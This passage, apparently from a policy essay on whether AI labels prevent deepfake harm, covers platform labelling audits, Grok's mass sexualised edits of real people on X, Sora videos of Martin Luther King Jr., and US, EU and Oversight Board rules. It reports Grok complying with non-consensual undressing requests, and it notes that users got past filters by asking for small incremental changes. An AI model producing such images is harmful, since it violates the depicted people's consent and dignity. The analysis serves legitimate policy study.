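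Some of the makers had barely thought about what they were doing. Malik was surprised at how easy the software was to use, and said he didn't worry about it until he got home. Flynn and colleagues think this is a reason to intervene when someone is about to make an image. A warning that the person in the photograph could be seriously hurt, and that making the image may be a crime, would give someone like Malik information he seems to have lacked. It would do little to stop a man who wants to hurt the person, but software that blocked the image from being made could stop both men.

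## Audits and incidents on platforms

AI labels fail on social media in two ways. Often the label never reaches the viewer because nobody attaches it or a platform loses it. In other cases, viewers know a picture is artificial, but it still harms the person in it. Platforms can reduce the first problem with better engineering, but more labels won't solve the second.

### Labels that never arrive

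Several groups have tested whether platforms label AI content by posting it themselves and counting the labels. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that it had put 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

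For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post journalists made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and checked that the file contained Content Credentials, the signed metadata that C2PA oversees. They posted it on eight platforms, and all eight removed the metadata. Only YouTube told users that the clip might not be real, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that people had to click to see. A test of one clip can't show how often platforms label AI videos. But Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of these platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee, so unfamiliarity with the standard can't explain the result.

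Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. According to IPTC, many of the remaining gaps arose because generators and platforms used different metadata formats. OpenAI and Google recorded the AI origin in C2PA metadata, while Meta recorded it in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn read only C2PA metadata, so it missed Meta's files. Pinterest looked for both but couldn't interpret the more complex C2PA records that Google used. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each missed files from one of the three companies, which probably explains why both labelled 67% of the content.

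Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran the broadest upload test so far in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). On 21 September 2026, they posted 17 files from ten AI tools on four platforms, although YouTube could take only the eight videos. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Share labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
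| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two columns are based on different files and tools, so the changes are only a rough guide to progress. Instagram's improvement is probably too large to be due to the choice of sample. It wasn't reading C2PA metadata in March, but in September it labelled every file from Google and OpenAI. YouTube recognised all of OpenAI's content in March but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test.

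Fifteen of the 17 files contained a machine-readable mark. Those 15 accounted for 52 of the uploads, and the platforms labelled only 34 of those uploads. Most of the generator companies had therefore marked their files, and the information was getting lost at the platforms. The EU's rules are weak here because Article 50 doesn't oblige platforms to keep the marks.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original metadata was gone, although OpenAI's and Google's detection tools could still recognise files from those companies. Anyone who uploads such a download elsewhere shares a file with fewer clues to its origin. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

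### What happens to content that other people post

Upload tests measure labelling under the best conditions, because the researchers leave the marks in place and are not trying to fool anyone. To study how labelling works on other people's posts, researchers have to collect those posts and judge for themselves which ones are AI-generated.

Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026 and examined 500 of them closely. Of these, 400 came from searches for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, where a deceptive video could do public harm. The researchers found 43 deepfakes among the 400, counting realistic fakes of events and places as well as of people, as EU law does. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, had a platform label. Because the sample is small, the true share for such searches could plausibly be from about 20% to 47%. Labelling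 rates were generally much higher for posts found through terms such as "madewithai", which advertise the use of AI.

The researchers called a post artificial only when they could see clear signs of it, so they probably missed the best fakes. They suspected this too, because five posts they couldn't identify as artificial had AI labels. The deepfakes they found whose view counts were available had a median of 160,000 views.

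Labelling rates are lower still for AI content that is also false. In October 2025, fact-checkers assessed random samples of posts from six large platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. According to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation they found had a visible label, and nearly all of the labelled posts were on TikTok. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, an earlier audit of search results, put Instagram's labelling rate at 23%, based on only 13 posts.

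These studies differ too much to show a trend, but they fit the worry that labels are scarcest where deception is most likely. If viewers also take a missing label as a sign of truth, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey suggests, patchy labelling may make some unlabelled fakes more believable.

A platform can also apply a label that few people see. In the full collection of posts, Instagram displayed 60% of its AI labels directly and left the rest in the post's description, while YouTube displayed 82% directly. None of the audits measured whether users noticed the labels, believed them or changed their minds, so even a rate of 100% would not show that the labels affected users.

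YouTube handles labels separately from objections by people whose faces appear in AI videos. In May 2026 it began labelling AI videos automatically, whether or not their creators disclosed the use of AI. It described the labels as informational and said they wouldn't reduce a video's recommendations or advertising income. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026), YouTube also let all adults request the removal of AI videos that use their faces, an option previously open only to public figures.

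### Grok's public edits

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the company that owns the social network X. Anyone can mention Grok's public X account in a reply to a post and ask it a question or request a change to a picture. The account then posts its response in the same thread. From late December 2025, users flooded it with requests to undress people in photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses.

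Anyone who followed such a thread could see the original photograph, the request and a reply from an account called Grok, so they would have learned nothing new from an "AI-generated" label. The case is therefore close to a natural example of the known fake, at least for people who saw the picture in its thread.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that someone who wanted to make a sexual deepfake used to have to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with one public reply, often under the photograph itself.

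The surge in Grok images on X began on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *The New York Times*, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. X then restricted image requests to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. By then several governments had opened investigations.

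### Counting the images

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in the 11 days from 29 December and classified them with the help of an AI tool. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center counted 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The Center also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000.

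A random sample of that size puts the 65% within one percentage point of the true figure, if the tool classified the images correctly. The definition of "sexualised" affects the figure much more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that it covered photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, pictures of sexual fluids, and pictures of anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing". An ordinary beach photograph would count as sexualised under that definition.

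Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January and another to decide whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts were sexualised images of women. Applied to all 4.4 million images, that share gives at least 1.8 million. This doesn't conflict with the larger estimate, which also includes men and children and covers slightly different dates.

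Neither count shows whether the person in any particular image consented. The Center didn't examine the requests or the original pictures. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports the Center's caution that it couldn't tell edited photographs from images Grok invented, or know whether an original was already sexualised. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show invented people or people who asked for the picture. Summaries soon omitted this caution. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, describes all of the roughly 3 million images as non-consensual.

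Some evidence suggests that many of Grok's images of people were made without their consent. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok in the last week of December came from someone other than the author of the original post. This is only indirect evidence about consent, because the figure includes people asking Grok factual questions and the author of a post isn't always the person in the picture.

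Fontana and colleagues examined each request together with the image that Grok produced. They collected public conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after X's restrictions, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as possible sexual edits of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The other 1,469 requests, or 96%, referred to the person as somebody else.

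Even this doesn't settle whether there was consent in each case. A user can pretend to be the woman in a photograph, and a couple could agree on a request that one of them then posts. But it would take a great many such agreements to account for 96%. Even if only 1% of the Center's 3 million images from January showed a real person who hadn't agreed, that would still be 30,000 images.

The fall from 65% to 3% doesn't measure how well X's restrictions worked, because the studies counted different things. The Center counted anyone in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only images that complied with a request to sexualise a real person. They have no comparable figures from before the restrictions, but they do show that Grok was still complying with some of these requests weeks later. Nine users were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so suspending a few persistent users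 might have prevented many of them.

### What a label could have added

One woman found a sexualised picture of herself on X on 5 January. Conger and colleagues report that she replied "Immediately delete this" and added that she hadn't given permission. She objected to the picture and its publication, and didn't suggest that anyone had mistaken it for a real photograph. Her complaint resembles those of people who told Flynn and colleagues that they felt violated by images they knew were fake.

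An AI label could still have helped people who saw the images outside their original threads. Engadget reported that images remained available at their direct web addresses even after X had removed the posts. Someone who opened one of those links would see neither the request nor Grok's name. A label embedded in the picture could stop that viewer from thinking the woman had posed for it, but Grok would have had to refuse the request to prevent the picture from being made.

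Refusing requests for sexual images does not stop all of them. Conger and colleagues found that, after the January restrictions, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. It also continued to make sexual images in private through its app and website. Fontana and colleagues found that users often asked for small changes, such as a shorter hem, a more transparent fabric or a different pose. Each change might be innocent in a fashion picture, so a filter that looks only for nudity or explicit words would miss many of these requests.

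### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

Non-sexual fakes can also degrade people. OpenAI released the Sora app in September 2025, and users soon made realistic videos of dead celebrities. Some showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery shop, fleeing from the police or making racist remarks. Sora put a visible watermark on its clips, but other services appeared that removed it, so some people may have seen unmarked copies.

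Bernice King asked people to stop the AI videos of her father, Martin Luther King Jr. In Fortune (2025), she objects that they used his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, had asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him because "it's NOT what he'd want". She knew they were fake. A watermark could protect King's reputation with viewers who would otherwise believe a video of him stealing, but it wouldn't address either daughter's complaint.

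In October 2025 OpenAI paused Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) describes a joint statement in which the company recognised "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said that their families should ultimately control how others use their likenesses.

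The free speech concern is serious. A family that can veto a cruel joke can also veto a documentary reconstruction or an unflattering but accurate scene, and the pause also stopped respectful videos of King. But it is hard to see what historical understanding anyone gains from a video of King robbing a shop. OpenAI could have tried to block only degrading videos, but it would have had to judge each one. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that the company closed Sora in March 2026.

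### A president, his opponents and satire

On 18 October 2025, millions of Americans joined "No Kings" marches against President Trump. That evening he posted an AI video in which he wears a crown, flies a fighter jet and drops brown sludge on protesters. Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet* (2025) reports that "KING TRUMP" was written on the jet. The Express Tribune's *AI-generated 'King Trump' dumps on ‘No Kings’ protestors from fighter jet* mentions a watermark with the creator's username. The watermark isn't an AI label, but hardly anyone could have needed one to tell that the video was fake.

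Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, defended the video by saying that Trump "is using satire to make a point," according to Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025). The defence has some substance, because the marchers accused Trump of behaving like a king and the video mocks the accusation by playing along with it. Political satire has always been crude, and a rule against humiliating pictures would also protect presidents from their critics.

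Critics replied that the video degraded citizens for protesting. Evaristus Odinikaeze, an investment banker quoted by Common Dreams, called it "debasement" and objected to treating humiliation as humour. The White House communications director supported that reading by celebrating the video as an attack on "these No Kings losers". Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, then posted an AI video of excrement falling on Johnson's head and called that satire too, according to The Independent's *Democrat posts video of poop on Mike Johnson's head*.

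Both sides can be right, because satire can also degrade people. In discussing the Shaked leaflet, Keren-Paz separated fair comment on her politics from gratuitous humiliation. By that distinction, the crown seems easier to defend than the sludge. People will disagree about where to draw the line, and disclosure can't settle the argument because they aren't disputing whether the video is real.

Disclosure matters more when a political video looks like a recording. The same month, the Republican committee that campaigns for Senate seats published AI-generated footage of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying "every day gets better" about a government shutdown. The quotation was genuine but the footage was fake, with a tiny watermark in the corner mentioning AI. A larger label would have corrected anyone who thought they were watching Schumer speak, but it might also have led some viewers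 to conclude that he had never said the words.

In February 2026 Trump posted a video that combined both problems. It repeated discredited claims of vote-rigging in the 2020 election, then showed the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama on the bodies of apes. DW reports that the White House first defended the clip as an "internet meme". The post later disappeared and the White House blamed a member of staff, but Trump refused to apologise, according to Michigan Public's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026). A fact-check could rebut the election claims. Critics objected to the ape images because racists have long used that comparison to dehumanise Black people, and calling the clip a meme doesn't address that objection.

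## What laws and platform rulings allow a disclaimer to excuse

Many US state laws let the maker of a deepfake of an election candidate escape liability by adding a disclaimer, but New York and California reject that defence for sexual deepfakes. These choices are evidence of what lawmakers think the harm is, but they don't show whether the lawmakers are right.

### Two Californian laws from the same day

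On 3 October 2019, California's governor signed two deepfake bills, both by Assembly member Marc Berman. AB 730 restricted deceptive recordings of candidates but exempted any that carried a notice saying they had been manipulated. AB 602 let people sue over sexual deepfakes, and under the text on LegiScan, a disclaimer is not a defence. Other states also let a disclaimer excuse election deepfakes but not sexual ones.

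| Law | What it restricts | Effect of a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 730 (2019) | Deceptive recordings of a candidate in the 60 days before an election | Exempts the recording |
| Washington State's election law (2023) | AI-altered candidates in election advertising | Gives the sponsor a defence |
| Michigan's election law (2023) | Deceptive AI media in the 90 days before an election | Exempts the media |
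| California Civil Code 1708.86 | Publishing sexual deepfakes, or helping others to | No defence |
| New York Civil Rights Law 52-c | Publishing sexual deepfakes | No defence |

The simplest explanation is that lawmakers thought election fakes do harm by misleading voters and sexual fakes do harm in some other way. But they may also have exempted labelled election fakes because American courts strongly protect political speech, and they may have rejected disclaimers on sexual fakes partly because anyone can crop them out. New York's clause repeats California's 2019 wording almost exactly, so the two states probably did not reach this view independently.

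California has since amended its law through AB 621, in force from 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Section 1708.86 of the California Civil Code*. Under the current text, in California Legislature's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), a publisher still can't use as a defense a disclaimer that the person shown "did not participate in or authorize" the material. Under a new clause, a service whose primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes can't defend itself by pointing to a notice that forbids users to depict people without consent. An operator could post such a notice while knowing that most customers ignore it.

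A disclaimer can help the person suing. Under both states' laws, she has to show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that she had not consented. A caption admitting that she never authorised the picture is strong evidence of that. The label "AI-generated" is weaker evidence, because people can agree to appear in AI pictures. Both states require a signed agreement that describes the material. A publisher who has that agreement doesn't need a disclaimer, and a disclaimer can't replace it.

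Both laws exempt material of legitimate public concern, work with political or news value, and constitutionally protected commentary, although a person's fame alone isn't enough to exempt a depiction of them. Sexual satire of a politician might therefore be lawful with or without a label. Both laws also cover only realistic depictions, so they don't apply to cartoons.

### Could a label take an image outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act?

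The federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) has no clause about disclaimers. It criminalizes publishing a "digital forgery" of an adult online without that person's consent if the publisher intends or causes harm, with exceptions that include matters of public concern. Psychological harm is enough, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone believed the picture was real. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

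The definition of a digital forgery is less clear. An intimate picture made with software counts only if a reasonable person, viewing it "as a whole", would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the individual. If a man posts a realistic nude fake of a colleague with "AI-GENERATED" printed across it, his lawyer could argue that the whole picture includes the label, so a reasonable person could tell it from a genuine photograph. American courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about what a criminal law means in the defendant's favour.

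A prosecutor could reply that the test concerns how the woman looks in the picture. Anyone could print the same words on a genuine photograph, so they don't distinguish a fake from a real one. The defence lawyer's reading would also let people avoid the Act with a caption, even though the Act covers psychological harm that a caption may do little to prevent. The question appears to be open, but the prosecutor seems to have the better argument, especially if the label is small or outside the picture. That argument is weaker if the label covers most of her body.

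A platform may still have to remove a labelled fake even if publishing it is not a crime. Skadden's *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025) gives 19 May 2026 as the deadline for platforms to comply with the Act's removal rules, which require them to take down a picture within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. The rules apply to any "intimate visual depiction" published without consent and don't mention digital forgeries. Since the Act defines a forgery as an intimate visual depiction that also passes the indistinguishability test, the broader term presumably includes some fakes that fail it. The removal system also potentially reaches a broader range of content according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), which criticises the law.

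The same wording affects whether victims can sue. The Act gives them no express right to do so, but a 2022 federal law lets people sue when someone shares intimate images of them without their consent. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General, calls it unsettled whether that law covers digital forgeries. Congress created separate crimes for real and fake images and left the 2022 law unchanged, which suggests that victims can sue only over real ones. But the 2022 law may cover forgeries too, because Congress also defined a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

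### The DEFIANCE Act

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress), a pending bill, would settle both questions for civil lawsuits. It would let people sue over sexual deepfakes, using almost the same test of whether a picture is indistinguishable from an authentic one. Such a picture would count even if a label, accompanying information or the setting indicates that it is fake.

A defendant might argue that the added clause covers only pictures that already meet the test, and that a labelled picture doesn't. But that reading would leave the clause with no effect, and courts usually avoid such readings. In a case under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a defendant could cite the bill to argue that Congress would have mentioned labels in the earlier Act if it had meant to disregard them. A prosecutor could answer that the bill only spells out what the same words already meant. Neither argument is very strong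 while the bill is not law.

Neither text covers crude fakes, even unlabeled ones, because no reasonable person would mistake them for photographs. A woman whose face is clumsily pasted onto a nude body may still find the image humiliating. If the wrong lies in using her image without consent, as Benn argues, it is hard to see why the picture has to be convincing. The requirement does protect cartoons and caricatures, which may be a good enough reason to keep it.

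Unlike the state laws, the bill includes a reason for disregarding labels. Its findings state that the harms of sexual deepfakes "are not mitigated through labels". That is too strong, because the same findings list damage to victims' reputations and employment, and some of that damage depends on people believing the picture is real, as Taylor's manager did. The weaker claim that labels leave too much harm to excuse the publisher would be enough to justify the bill's rule, and it fits Kugler and Pace's survey, in which labels did not make sexual deepfakes seem less wrong.

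The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). It was still stalled in the House of Representatives on 17 November, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on* (2026). The digital-rights group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before it breaks in December.

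### Two Oversight Board decisions

Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, has directly considered whether a label would be enough. Its decision of 25 July 2024, *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures*, concerned two sexual deepfakes. One showed an Indian public figure and came from an Instagram account that described itself as sharing only AI-generated images of Indian women. The other, posted in a Facebook group for AI creations, showed a hand groping an American public figure, whom the caption named. The person who posted it said they had wanted to entertain people, not to degrade anyone.

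People who saw either image where it first appeared therefore probably knew it was fake. The Board ruled that neither image belonged on Meta's platforms. In an earlier case about an altered video of President Biden, it had recommended labels to keep viewers from being misled. It found labels insufficient for the sexual images because the harm comes from "the sharing and viewing of the image itself", not solely from deception.

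"Not solely" means that some of the harm could still depend on people believing the image is real. The decision mentions an 18-year-old woman in Pakistan whose father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral. They may well have thought it was real. The Board didn't test the effects of labels, so its ruling is a legal judgment that draws on research about victims. Under the human-rights standard it applies, a restriction on speech must be the least intrusive measure that would achieve its purpose. A label is less intrusive than removal, but the Board concluded that a label would not protect the woman in the picture.

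The Board also wanted Meta to treat signs that a sexual image is AI-generated as evidence that the person in it had not consented. A hashtag truthfully disclosing that the image was AI-generated would then count against whoever posted it, much as a disclaimer can in a Californian lawsuit. This could discourage people from labelling sexual fakes. The Board acknowledged that its approach would also affect some images that people had agreed to.

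The second decision, the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), concerned a private woman. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. One of her friends reported it as an AI-generated impersonation made without her consent. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report or the friend's appeal until the Board took up the case. Meta then restricted the video to adults but left it online, saying it had no indication that the woman was "a real person" because she hadn't reported the video herself, though she had already closed her account.

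The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It repeated that a label would not be enough and rejected the age restriction because the video could keep circulating. It also recommended letting users choose trusted friends or relatives to report such content for them. This would have helped in this case only if the woman had named her friend in advance.

An AI label could still sometimes help the person who posted the content. The Board accepts that disclosing the use of AI, when nothing in the post points to a real person, may support the conclusion that the woman in it is invented. The label can then be evidence that the user needed no one's consent, though it doesn't excuse using a real person's image without consent.

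Provenance records could also help moderators in cases like this. Meta told the Board that it was not detecting provenance metadata in videos at scale when the user posted this one, so the video had no AI label. The Board wants Meta to treat these records as a sign that sexual content may be fake and therefore non-consensual. A moderator could remove a video because of its provenance record, even if telling viewers about the record would do little for the woman.

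### The EU ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. In its 2026 decision, the Oversight Board described the agreement behind the ban as covering non-consensual sexual and intimate content and child sexual abuse material, with "nudification" apps as the typical example.

The disclosure duties in Article 50 of the AI Act let a company offer an image generator as long as the output carries a machine-readable mark. An undressing app remains banned even if it marks every picture it produces. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for a missing label.

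The ban fits the school case much better than a labelling duty does. The AI Act still places no duty on the boy who made a nude picture of his classmate, but the company behind his app is no longer allowed to offer it in the EU. If he can't find another app, he can't make such a picture.

Regulators can recognise an undressing app from its advertising. General image generators are harder to deal with, because most of what they produce is harmless and an uploaded photograph doesn't show whether the woman in it has agreed to a sexual edit. Developers could ask for proof of consent, but people can forge it. Refusing all such edits would also stop adults from making sexual pictures of themselves, though that seems a minor loss. The ban will also be difficult to enforce against operators outside Europe and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

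### Labels as the less restrictive remedy

American courts normally uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if the government shows that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. If a deepfake does harm only by deceiving people, a label looks like an obvious alternative to a ban.

*Kohls v. Bonta* challenged a California law on election deepfakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". He marked it as a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying so. California then passed AB 2839, which banned certain deceptive election content for 120 days before a vote and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, Kohls sued on 17 September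 2024, the day the governor signed the law, and Judge John Mendez blocked its enforcement on 2 October. In August 2025 Mendez struck the law down for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The case poses a problem for supporters of both compulsory labels and bans. AB 2839 allowed satire only if it carried a disclaimer in letters at least as large as any others in the video. In Kohls's video, the disclaimer would have filled the screen, and Mendez thought it would drown out the joke. He considered counter-speech (criticism and correction by other people) a less restrictive remedy. But his 2024 order left in place a narrower rule requiring spoken disclosures in audio-only recordings.

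Lawmakers therefore have to weigh a large label, which restricts speech more, against a small one, which people may overlook, as some participants did in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments. Fact-checks, a form of counter-speech, did not restore Nancy Pelosi's and Sybrand Buma's reputations after the fake speeches. A judge can accept this evidence and still prefer counter-speech, because the First Amendment protects a great deal of speech that unfairly damages politicians.

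Supporters of consent rules reply that a less restrictive remedy, such as a label, has to address the same harm. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana have upheld laws against sharing genuine intimate images without consent. Those laws can't be protecting viewers from falsehood, because the images are real, and labeling them as real would not help the people in them. Kugler and Pace argue that courts should treat sexual deepfakes the same way.

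The comparison is imperfect because only a genuine image exposes a person's real body. A court that upheld the earlier laws because they protect private information could decide that a labelled fake reveals none. To uphold a ban on such fakes, the court might have to recognise a separate interest in controlling sexual images of oneself. That interest seems at least as strong as the interest in privacy, but these rulings don't establish it.

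An interest in controlling every kind of image of oneself would be much broader. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes a bill that would require platforms to remove AI deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed. Few politicians would license a video that mocks them, so a rule like this needs strong exceptions for satire and news. De Ruiter's right to digital self-representation raises the same problem.

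A rule limited to sexual images is easier to defend. Fight for the Future supports the DEFIANCE Act partly because it considers the bill specific enough not to censor lawful speech. But California Civil Liberties Advocacy opposed an early version of AB 621 over free speech, platform liability and the scope of enforcement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Deepfake pornography* (2025).

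### Remedies that don't rely on informing viewers

If a generator blocks a sexual deepfake, nobody has to find or remove it later. But this only works if the system's developers cooperate. The Californian committee notes that people have exploited open-source image models to build undressing sites, and that some of the most popular received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Filters can also miss things, as Grok's did.

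AB 621 puts pressure on the companies that keep undressing sites running. If a victim or public prosecutor sends such a company evidence that it is serving an illegal site, and the company doesn't stop within 30 days, the law presumes that it is knowingly or recklessly helping the site. This could work even if the site's operator is anonymous or abroad, as long as they depend on a supplier that California can reach. But the site can stay online for most of those 30 days, and its operator can look for another supplier.

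Removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act is faster, but it comes after publication. The victim or a representative has to find the picture, tell the platform where it is and sign a request. Thousands of people could see it during the 48 hours the platform has to respond. The Oversight Board warned in 2024 that even a 48-hour wait for a review can be harmful. Meta then automatically closed many reports that nobody had reviewed within 48 hours, which is how the image of the Indian public figure stayed online.

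Fast removal can also suppress lawful speech. The Act protects platforms that remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, while the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that fail to remove what they should. A platform that is unsure is therefore safer removing the picture. The Act sets no specific penalty for a false request, so a politician could use one to get rid of an embarrassing but lawful image. A rule that lets platforms restore wrongly removed pictures would help, but the victim of a deepfake would then risk seeing it go back up.

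A platform can block copies of a banned picture so that victims don't have to report it repeatedly. Meta converts the picture into a string of data called a hash, stores the hash in a bank and checks other images on its platforms against it. Meta used this method to remove the picture of the American public figure automatically, but it banked the Indian picture only after the Board asked why it hadn't. Meta said it had relied on news reports to identify the American picture as one that was spreading. A private person's picture will rarely be in the news, so that approach would be less likely to help her.

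Matching also misses new images. The Digital Rights Foundation told the Board that these banks contain only known images, and anyone with a generator can make another in seconds. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires even less of platforms, which must only make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". A cropped or recoloured picture is arguably not identical. Looser matching would catch more of these copies but would also remove more innocent pictures.

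Facial recognition could find new pictures of someone who had registered her face. The Board rejected this idea in its 2026 decision because of the risks of surveillance and bias. The objection is reasonable, though some victims might accept those risks if they would otherwise have to search for the pictures themselves.

Making the creator liable addresses the lack of consent more directly. The DEFIANCE Act would make people liable for sharing a sexual deepfake, making one in order to share it, or asking for one and receiving it. Someone who makes one and keeps it would also be liable if he knew or recklessly ignored that the woman had not consented and that making it had harmed her or was likely to. Keren-Paz would object to that last rule because he regards private creation as a form of fantasy. California's narrower law generally requires the material to reach the public, but it treats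 running an undressing service as creating and disclosing sexual deepfakes.

Victims could claim $150,000 under the DEFIANCE Act without proving their financial losses, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. But a teenager with no money may never pay a large award. A victim also has to discover the picture and identify its maker, which may be impossible, according to the bill's own findings. Even if she succeeds, a lawsuit could draw more attention to the picture, although the bill would allow courts to let her use a pseudonym to protect her privacy. New York and California also leave in place Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A victim who can't identify who posted the picture may therefore have nobody to sue.

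A provenance record could sometimes help her identify the maker. If a watermark showed which company's generator had produced the picture, she could ask a court to order the company to disclose the account behind it. But the company would need to have kept the records, and if the maker had used a downloaded model without a watermark, she would have nothing to trace.
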